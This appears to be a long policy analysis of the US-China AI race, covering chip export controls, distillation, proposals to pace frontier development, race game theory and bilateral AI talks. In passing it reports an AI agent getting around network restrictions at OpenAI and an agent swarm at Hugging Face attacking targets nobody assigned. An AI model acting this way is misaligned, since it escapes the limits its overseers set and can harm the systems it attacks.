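Distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from a rival's much larger training run. It is hard to measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress, but the results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are consistent with a substantial contribution. The model topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, but did badly at attacking browsers. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. American companies' public models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a developer training on their answers would get many good ones about ordinary programming and few about exploits. Moonshot may also have cared less about exploits.

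Chinese developers cannot distil an American model until they have access to it, so American companies could lengthen China's lag by releasing models later or to fewer users, and by blocking accounts that seem to be collecting answers to train other models. Ahmed lists such defences among the pressures on Chinese developers.

China has plenty of researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing share stay to work. Mint reports that Stanford's index puts China ahead in AI publications, citations and patents, while American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35. Published research helps both countries, but probably helps the country that is behind more, because it shows which expensive experiments are worth repeating.

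Energy is also an advantage for China. The country generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can run less efficient chips. Computing capacity equal to a million H100s would need about 2.1 gigawatts at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data centre. But spare electricity cannot make up for missing chips. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many accounts of China's advantages mistake resources for useful capabilities.

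### The bills in Congress

Eastland reports that the defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed in early December 2026, is to include two export-control measures besides the Chip Security Act.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The H200 is one generation older, so officials could still license it. The act also contains provisions against renting advanced chips overseas. The Standard reports that it would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. That would make it harder for a later president to relax the rules.

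Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over controls on chipmaking machines, and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier version would have banned firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version would allow servicing with American permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, so Chinese factories still buy a lot of foreign equipment.

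A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over renting computing power. Eastland does not name it among the measures in the defence bill. The November rule works around the lack of explicit authority by making a licence for the chips depend on who will use them.

### Do the controls preserve the lead?

The best evidence that export controls keep China behind is the sixteenfold difference in computing power, despite China's ample money, engineers and electricity. Chinese companies smuggle chips and rent them abroad at considerable risk and cost, which they would hardly do if Huawei could meet their needs. The delays at Zhipu are further evidence. Interconnects finds that the ECI gap has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The controls have at least not failed outright, even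 though they left Chinese companies largely free to rent chips abroad for most of that time.

By contrast, Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the LiveBench comparison, doubts that American supremacy can last, because the gap in scores is narrowing. He attributes China's gains to growing expertise and to its researchers' skill in adapting models to domestic hardware. Every developer that moves to Ascend chips gives Huawei revenue and helps improve its software, which makes it easier for the next developer to move. A Chinese prototype of an EUV light source suggests that China could eventually master even the hardest part of the supply chain.

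This second argument is weaker against controls on tools and memory than against controls on chips. Refusing to sell H200s to China sends buyers to Huawei, but refusing to sell chipmaking machines to SMIC makes it harder for Huawei to supply those buyers. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 rules on high-bandwidth memory as intended to hold back China's own chip industry as well as its AI. Even without controls, China would want its own chips, because no government likes to depend on a rival for them. Selling it more American chips would therefore slow Huawei only somewhat, but it would immediately give Chinese developers more computing power.

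Whether strict controls make sense depends partly on when dangerous AI systems arrive. If they arrive within two or three years, computing power today matters more than leverage in the 2030s, and the case for strict controls is strong. If they take a decade or more, strict controls may use up the United States' leverage too early.

### How long the lead might last

If the controls work as their supporters hope, China would probably stay six to nine months behind, and the lag could grow to more than a year as smuggling, renting and distillation become harder. The two and a half years calculated above is a rough upper limit, which assumes that China keeps its present share of computing power and loses every other form of help. The lead would be safest while China lacks EUV machines and enough high-bandwidth memory. That may start to change before 2028 if memory output rises as Epoch AI forecasts.

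Even if the export controls mainly strengthen Huawei, China would need years to catch up in computing power. If its stock quadrupled every year while the American stock doubled, the sixteenfold gap would close in four years. If China's stock only tripled each year, closing the gap would take almost seven. Chinese models could catch up sooner, because Chinese developers already achieve far more than would be expected from their chips. The United States might lose its leverage even earlier. Once Chinese companies have enough of Huawei's Ascend chips, a threat to withhold Nvidia's would put little pressure on them, and trackers or licence checks built into American chips would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power.

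## Would American restraint hand China the lead?

American AI developers are probably six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Since September 2026, several chief executives of the American companies have said they want to slow down. They call this pacing, which means setting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. The usual objection is that China would not slow down with them and would therefore take the lead.

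### Four views of slowing down

President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress). Bessent added that if China led, nothing else would matter (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*). Both men treat AI as a contest from which the loser cannot recover. Trump also disputes the danger and has called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" (Mint, *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*). If he is right about the danger, slowing down has drawbacks and no benefits.

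Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to use part of the American lead over China for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the attack on Hugging Face in July showed that a swarm of agents may go after targets nobody gave it. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

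Anthropic's CEO proposes embedded evaluators, then an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. But Kumari reports that he also accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. In a CBS interview relayed by Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026), he said the hardest dilemma is a China that refuses to slow down. He therefore also wants to widen the democracies' lead, with tighter controls on chips and measures against unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

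Others put more weight on mutual commitments that each party can check. In the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier AI companies asked for the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Nearly 1,400 had signed it by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). Singer considers verification essential because trust is scarce. Leicht warns that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer stays out.

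The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has examined the statement's claims. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. They say any intervention should avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they want governments to prepare for it, partly by speeding up work on verification.

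The remaining view is that restraint can be right even for a country acting alone, because an unsafe system harms whoever builds it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. The paper recommends mutual restraint, but a government that accepted this reasoning would have less to gain from winning the race, whatever its rivals did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that fear of a rival's decisive advantage can drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners.

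### The arithmetic of a lead

A lead in months shrinks at the difference between the two countries' speeds:

time until the lead is gone = lead / (rival's speed − leader's speed)

Suppose the United States has a four-month lead over China, measured in months of progress at today's pace. If the United States slows to half that pace while China maintains it, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and is gone in eight months. If China partly follows the American frontier, and so slows to three-quarters of today's pace, the lead lasts 16 months. If China also slows to half of today's pace, the lead stays at four months.

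Safety researchers care more about how long dangerous models are delayed. If American developers work at half speed for eight months, they make four months of progress, which delays those models by four months. The table shows the same calculation for longer leads. A seven-month lead is close to recent estimates, and a nine-month lead allows for models that American companies have not released.

| American lead | China at full speed | China at three-quarters speed |
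|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Gone in 8 months, 4 months gained | Gone in 16 months, 8 months gained |
| 7 months | Gone in 14 months, 7 months gained | Gone in 28 months, 14 months gained |
| 9 months | Gone in 18 months, 9 months gained | Gone in 36 months, 18 months gained |

If China does not slow down at all, the time American developers gain always equals their lead. Stopping uses up the lead faster than easing off, but it doesn't gain them any more time. Therefore, no lead in the table is long enough to provide Amodei's extra year or two unless China also slows down or export controls lengthen the lead.

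### How far China follows and how far it goes alone

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They distil American models, buy training data a few months after American companies do, at lower prices, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. The article estimates that without this drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States instead of six or seven.

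That estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress. Based on past trends, the sixteenfold American advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months. Better algorithms alone would take two and a half years to offset that advantage, but Chinese developers also keep adding chips. If their compute quadruples each year and better algorithms triple what each chip can achieve, their effective compute grows twelvefold a year. They would then reach today's American level in log 16 / log 12 years, or about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation cuts this lead by about half.

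Drafting can help China get close to the United States but not overtake it. To overtake, China would have to make up the full 13 or 14 months through its own work. If the United States slowed to half speed, it would then keep some lead for more than two years and gain over a year for safety. This is my reading of the figures in one optimistic case, and it depends heavily on the estimate for distillation. ChinaTalk admits that the evidence for that estimate is scarce.

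Two observations fit the idea that China depends on drafting. Kimi K3 is weak at browser attacks, where American safeguards leave little to copy. The gap has also been fairly stable for almost two years, even though Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company's extra compute should make its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart's.

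A better test is under way, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that these measures have cut the data collected by 90 to 99 percent. If China depends on distillation as much as the Institute for Progress believes, its lag should grow during 2027. An unchanged lag would be harder to interpret, because resellers still offer access to Claude, and customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes for them.

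Chinese companies have also found ways to get more out of scarce chips, and Kumari cites reports that they have made part of the standard model design cheaper to run. ChinaTalk doubts that these gains alone let them advance faster, since American companies can adopt the same methods and have the chips to run more experiments.

### When racing is the rational choice

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A promise to pause therefore means little without a penalty for breaking it. In a game of mutual assurance, each side prefers to pause if the other does and races only because it fears being left behind, so good verification may be enough to prevent a race.

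In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show that the same rivalry can take either form, depending on how bad each side thinks a loss of control would be. They assume that a country that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

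In a simplified version, two equal countries each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and both countries lose C in a catastrophe. Each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice, and a country that races alone always wins. Each country that races independently runs the 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so the risk is about 28 percent if both race. The table shows the average result for one country.

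| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.75 | −1.03 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing has a higher payoff than pausing whether the rival pauses (0.70 against 0.50) or races (0.08 against −0.15). When C is 2.5, it is an assurance game, in which the best reply is to match the rival's choice. When C is 5, pausing is better even if the rival races. The first shift happens at a C of about 2.3 and the second at about 2.8.

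The case for pausing alone holds only if a second country in the race adds to the danger. In this example, if only the first system built is dangerous and an equal rival will build it anyway, pausing alone is never worthwhile.

The result also depends on how much better winning is than losing safely. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the changes come at about 1.3 and 1.7, so restraint becomes rational much sooner. Trump and Bessent speak as if defeat were worth nothing. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. Trump and Bessent do not answer that question in their remarks.

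Real rivals are not equal, and Roussel and colleagues find that a country far enough ahead can pause without losing anything. In another outcome, which they call Subversion, a worried leading country pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan would lead to this outcome, and that only greater fear of catastrophe in Beijing would end it, whatever happens to China's chip supply. That probably overstates the role of fear, because the model counts computing power as part of the gap between the countries, and the country behind has less to gain from racing when that gap is wider.

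### What the best-known race model assumes

The standard model of how a race erodes safety comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting its level of precaution. The winner's level of precaution, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI is safe. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At an enmity of 1, a team minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

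With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the outcome is simple:

leader's precautions = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader takes precautions of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If it took more, the other team would drop its own precautions and overtake. If enmity falls to 0.5, the team behind has less reason to take risks, so the leader can double its precautions and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. A lead therefore gives the leader room for precautions, much as Amodei describes, but it has less room when the teams are more hostile.

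*Racing to the precipice* finds that adding teams can also increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that information about how capable each team is can do the same. Inspections that reveal a close race could therefore increase the danger if no one is bound to a limit. However, the model does not allow for an agreement, and inspections are usually meant to support one.

The model's other assumptions also favour racing. In it, the first AI decides everything, teams choose their precautions only once, and the team behind learns nothing from the leader. None of these assumptions fits the present competition well, least of all the last. A disaster in the model is also never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit, so restraint is rational more often in their results.

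An experiment gives some support to the idea that the team that is behind poses the greater safety risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired anonymous participants as rival companies for about ten rounds on average. In each round they could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made more progress by the end won. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. A short game between strangers is weak evidence about how governments would behave, but it suggests a risk in Amodei's plan, because export controls that leave Chinese developers further behind could also make them less careful.

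### What happened when companies held back

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change came as competition grew, which supports the view that a promise is fragile when only one company makes it. It also fits Amodei's later argument that a developer can slow down only as much as its lead allows.

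OpenAI then paused training several times because its own systems had misbehaved. In August it announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September it paused more training after an agent got around network restrictions, and it shelved a model planned for October. Parrack estimates that such setbacks have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

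Chinese companies did not visibly gain. In October, Epoch AI still put them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and DeepSeek's strong LiveBench score that month came just after a new release. An American rival is more likely to have benefited. Anthropic had the top LiveBench score in October, although *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already described the company in September as beating OpenAI at its own game.

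These pauses are weak evidence about the effects of a national slowdown. They were short, and other American companies kept going, so the frontier may hardly have slowed. Chinese models also trail by about half a year, so any effect of having less to copy might not appear before spring 2027.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much damage, but one morning's trading is weak evidence about a race that may last years.

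### China regulated its own companies

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points to China as evidence that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive. He concedes that its testing requirements at first delayed some launches and pushed some companies away from generative AI, as Mint reports.

His example is good evidence that testing AI services offered to the public need not ruin an industry. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a slowdown, because China's rules mostly govern the output of these services and do not limit how much compute a company may use for training. A country that is behind also loses less from a delayed launch than a leader would, since it can keep learning from others in the meantime.

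### Restraint at different prices

A ban on one dangerous use, such as helping to design biological weapons, has little downside because developers can keep improving their models at everything else. The main drawback is that safeguards sometimes block legitimate biology work. Kumari reports that Amodei would accept an international agreement without strong verification if breaking it gave the violator no existential military advantage. A narrow ban could meet that condition more easily than a limit on training.

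A test before release costs a company sales, but the country could still keep its lead. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding each model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for new models to distil, so the gap between the two countries' best models might not change much and could even grow. But a delay would not prevent accidents before release, like the one at Hugging Face, because the company would still have the model.

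A speed limit on AI that improves AI would more directly address the danger Amodei describes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes such a limit one of five principles for American law, and Parekh reports that Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days. How much progress a company would lose depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose a company builds a model every 180 days and each makes research 20 percent faster than the last. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research would reduce the company's progress by about 1 percent, and waiting 90 days would reduce it by about 8 percent. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the 90-day wait would reduce progress by 25 percent. The rule would therefore slow companies only slightly while AI contributes little to research, but much more once AI is rapidly improving itself, which is when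 the rule is most needed.

A slowdown of all training uses up the lead fastest, but it requires a deep cut in computing power. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. On that estimate, a company would have to give up about three quarters of its research compute to work at half speed. It could use those chips for safety work or to serve customers, which would offset some of the loss.

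By the same estimate, a leading American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29 percent of its own compute, not counting any speed the Chinese company gains by drafting. The advantage would disappear if Beijing pooled three and a half times as much compute as China's leading company has, an objection Parrack discusses.

### How the four sides answer one another

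The Trump administration's best reply to Amodei is that nobody knows how large the American lead is. If Washington assumes a lead of nine months and the true figure is three, slowing to half speed would let China catch up in six months instead of eighteen. Recursive self-improvement could also turn a lead of a few months into a much larger difference in ability, so that would be a bad time to give up a lead. The administration can answer those who want mutual verification first by saying that the tools for checking what data centres compute may be years away. And if the United States stopped alone, China might still build the dangerous system, and Americans would have less influence over how safe it was.

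Amodei's supporters can answer that rushing is not always faster. OpenAI lost time when it had to stop, and Parrack notes that the company has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Evaluators and speed limits can also start before any treaty exists, whereas waiting for a treaty would leave the most dangerous period without them. In his second essay, Amodei replies to those who would stop alone that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely.

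Supporters of mutual pacing can point out that Beijing could make the same argument as Bessent, that China cannot pause because the Americans won't. Each government would then wait for the other until one of them had a reliable way to check whether the other had paused. They reply to Amodei that the American lead leaves little time to slow down. A seven-month lead allows a seven-month pause if China keeps going, and a company's lead over its American rivals is probably shorter still. Karpf adds that Amodei's company is currently winning, so a limit designed by the industry could protect its position. A halt by one country also does nothing about systems built elsewhere.

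Those who favour restraint, even by the United States alone, have a strong answer to the administration, which is that winning is worthless if the winner cannot control what it has built. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of strength irrelevant. They can answer Amodei that the time needed to make AI safe does not depend on the length of a lead, so developers might use up their whole lead and still not know how to proceed. And a government that expects its own system to cause a catastrophe has no reason to wait for a rival to sign an agreement before it stops.

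All of this depends on the size of the risk. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 percent figure from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If the risk in the simplified game were 2 percent, restraint would make sense only if a catastrophe were at least about 24 times as bad as victory is good, even if the rival also paused. Someone who expects a loss of control to mean human extinction could easily believe it would be that bad, but a government that expects a damaging accident would keep racing.

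## Would Washington and Beijing accept controls on themselves?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. According to the American side, they also agree that humans should be involved in major military decisions. As of early December 2026, none of this limits what either country may develop or lets anyone inspect a chip, a model or a data centre.

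### The talks so far

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi decided to start a regular dialogue between their governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent particularly wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (groups other than governments).

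During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two presidents scheduled the next round for November and added the incident channel. The American and Chinese texts largely match. Both the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither mentions a limit, a test or an inspection. But according to the fact sheet, both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence", while Xinhua's list keeps "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

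In a 10 November speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Exchanging methods would require little of either government, because each can describe how it tests models without revealing the models or the results. For the same reason, neither side would learn whether the other's models are safe.

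Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Bessent had pushed for action on chips for months, and his department helped direct and write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He then left for Shenzhen, where he planned to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and the incident channel with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) noted just before the summit that the talks had produced few tangible results. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting mention neither a common test nor a working incident channel. Trump and Xi are likely to meet again later in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

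### Human control of military decisions

Bessent announced an understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen meeting, but it does not appear in any written statement, and he gave two versions of it. In the broader one, humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the narrower one, no major military operation should start without a human. A commander who approved an air campaign once, then left an AI system to choose and strike a thousand targets, would satisfy the narrower version but not the broader one.

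The Trump administration has not explained which it means, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

The American and Chinese militaries both want to use more AI. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that the Pentagon announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its AI and drone capabilities. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. Neither effort necessarily breaks the understanding, but a person who has two seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation has little control over the decision.

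Trump described the results more broadly. He told reporters he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He did not name a rule that either country would have to follow.

### American objections

At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". His remarks to Fox News are compatible with narrow rules that the two governments set and apply themselves, but hardly with a treaty that involves international inspectors. He had already said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

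Congress would be another hurdle, because a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that rushing even domestic safety rules into law would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Both remarks appear in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Some Democrats want much stricter rules. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

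American officials also have a precedent for their fear that China would cheat. In 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets through cyberattacks for commercial gain. Chinese intrusions into American companies declined for a time, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. China denied it, and the two governments had no inspectors or other agreed way to settle the dispute. That history is a reason to distrust Chinese promises, but also to want verification.

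American companies would worry about their trade secrets. Their lead of several months rests partly on training methods that a Chinese inspector could learn by watching a data centre. In the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" technology theft, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Checks that reveal only whether a company complied would reduce the risk to trade secrets, but they are the least developed.

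### Chinese objections

Chinese officials and state media rejected the slowdown that American chief executives proposed in September. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club whose rules were written before anyone saw the guest list. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

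Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" while they slowed down. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to conclude that the plan asked China to stay behind. Beijing might still accept some limits. China Daily complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", which is an objection to who writes the rules. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in them, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

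China also claims that it does not seek an all-powerful superintelligence, only specialised systems that make its industries more productive. If that is true, China would give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence. American officials may doubt the claim, but they could test it by proposing such a ban.

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no proof. The summons may have been partly tactical, since it encouraged Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and came just after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. But the Chip Security Act would make part of the suspicion true by requiring location tracking or inventory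 monitoring as a condition of export.

Chinese officials have similar fears about American software. When they told users to remove Anthropic's models, they cited security flaws that allowed American surveillance, according to MacCarthy. Beijing would therefore have very little trust at first in a verification scheme that relied on American chips or firmware.

Chinese officials could easily see inspections as espionage, because even safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Inspectors in a data centre would learn far more. China accepts foreign inspectors at its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not refuse inspection on principle. But that convention applies the same ban to every member, and a chemical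 plant reveals less about a country's economic and military plans than its largest data centres would.

An honest Chinese register would also expose smuggling. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the register would list about 660,000 H100-equivalents that reached the country in breach of American law, and their serial numbers would help American investigators find the smugglers. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard told the Los Angeles Times that she doubts China will want a discussion that "jeopardizes any supply networks it has built". Washington might have to promise an amnesty for chips already in China, which would be hard to defend in Congress.

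### Which limits would freeze China's disadvantage

China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of computing power, not counting smuggled chips, and the United States has about 18 million, roughly 16 times as many. Whether a compute limit would lock in that difference depends on what the limit counts. The table compares four possible limits. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 took less.

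| Limit | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips for either country | Keeps an advantage of 16 to 1 | Cannot catch up |
| Both give up half their chips | Keeps an advantage of 16 to 1 | Cannot catch up |
| Two million H100-equivalents each | Gives up almost nine tenths of its chips | Can still add chips |
| 10^25 FLOP for any training run | Could not train another GPT-5 | Could train another Kimi K2.5 |

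Beijing would have good reason to reject the first two limits. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in September that fairness between the countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was speaking about relations in general, but a permanent advantage of 16 to 1 would not meet that standard.

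The other two limits would require the United States to give up more, so Washington would be the one to object. A ceiling on each training run would probably be easier to negotiate than equal stocks of chips, because American companies could keep their chips and use them to serve customers or run more experiments. China would still complain that American companies could run more experiments than its own.

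Beijing has held firmly to this objection in nuclear arms control. It has long declined to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear weapons, arguing that its own arsenal is much smaller. Trump asked for three-way talks again in September, according to the White House fact sheet, but Xinhua's list of outcomes does not mention them.

### Do export controls help or hurt?

Washington could offer to ease its export controls if Beijing accepts inspections. But the controls could also convince Beijing that verification is another way of holding China back.

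Those who see the chip controls as leverage can point out that China badly wants relief from them. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that Xi criticised them in Lima in 2024, at the meeting where he and Biden agreed on nuclear weapons. Daniel Remler of CNAS calls them the main obstacle to China's progress in AI, which matters increasingly to its economy and to Xi's goals. Washington could release chips in small batches as inspections went ahead, and stop if China blocked the inspections. It would lose that option if it gave the chips away first. The offer will also lose value as Huawei's chips improve, so there is a case for making it soon.

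Exchanging concessions in small batches would also help with distrust. Suppose Beijing values relief from the controls at 10 and puts the harm from opening its data centres at 6. If it thinks Washington is only 50 percent likely to keep its side, the expected benefit is 5, so it should refuse. If the exchange were split into ten equal rounds, Beijing would risk only 0.6 before learning whether Washington keeps its word. Washington would have a reason to keep it, because a broken promise would end the exchange. Washington would have the same protection against a Chinese breach.

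For now, though, American officials say the controls are not up for negotiation. Until that changes, the controls may preserve a technological lead, but they give Washington no bargaining power over inspections. Congress may make a trade even harder by passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. The weaker H200 may not be worth much as an offer. Bessent told CNBC of a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips.

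The opposing case starts from the similarity between verification and export enforcement, since both require knowing where chips are, who owns them and what they compute. The official who leads the AI talks for the United States also pushed for the latest chip rule, which appeared hours before he left for the summit. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably expect any inspection data to reach the people who enforce export controls. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, each new control also reduces what Washington could later offer.

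The diplomatic record only partly supports this view. Xi endorsed human control of nuclear weapons while complaining about US export controls, and three days after the new rule he spoke in Shenzhen of working together on AI risks. Export controls have therefore not stopped the two governments from making general statements. But none of those statements required China to reveal anything, so they are weak evidence about whether it would let inspectors in.

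Washington could make inspections look less like containment by keeping them separate from export enforcement. An agreement could forbid the use of inspection data in export cases, and inspectors could count chips without recording serial numbers. But without serial numbers, they could not follow individual chips from place to place, which would make it easier to build a hidden reserve.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests leaving chip exports to other meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. That makes sense for setting up an incident channel or exchanging testing methods. It would not work for inspections, because relief from export controls is probably the only thing Washington could offer that would persuade Beijing to accept inspectors.

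### Dangers both governments fear

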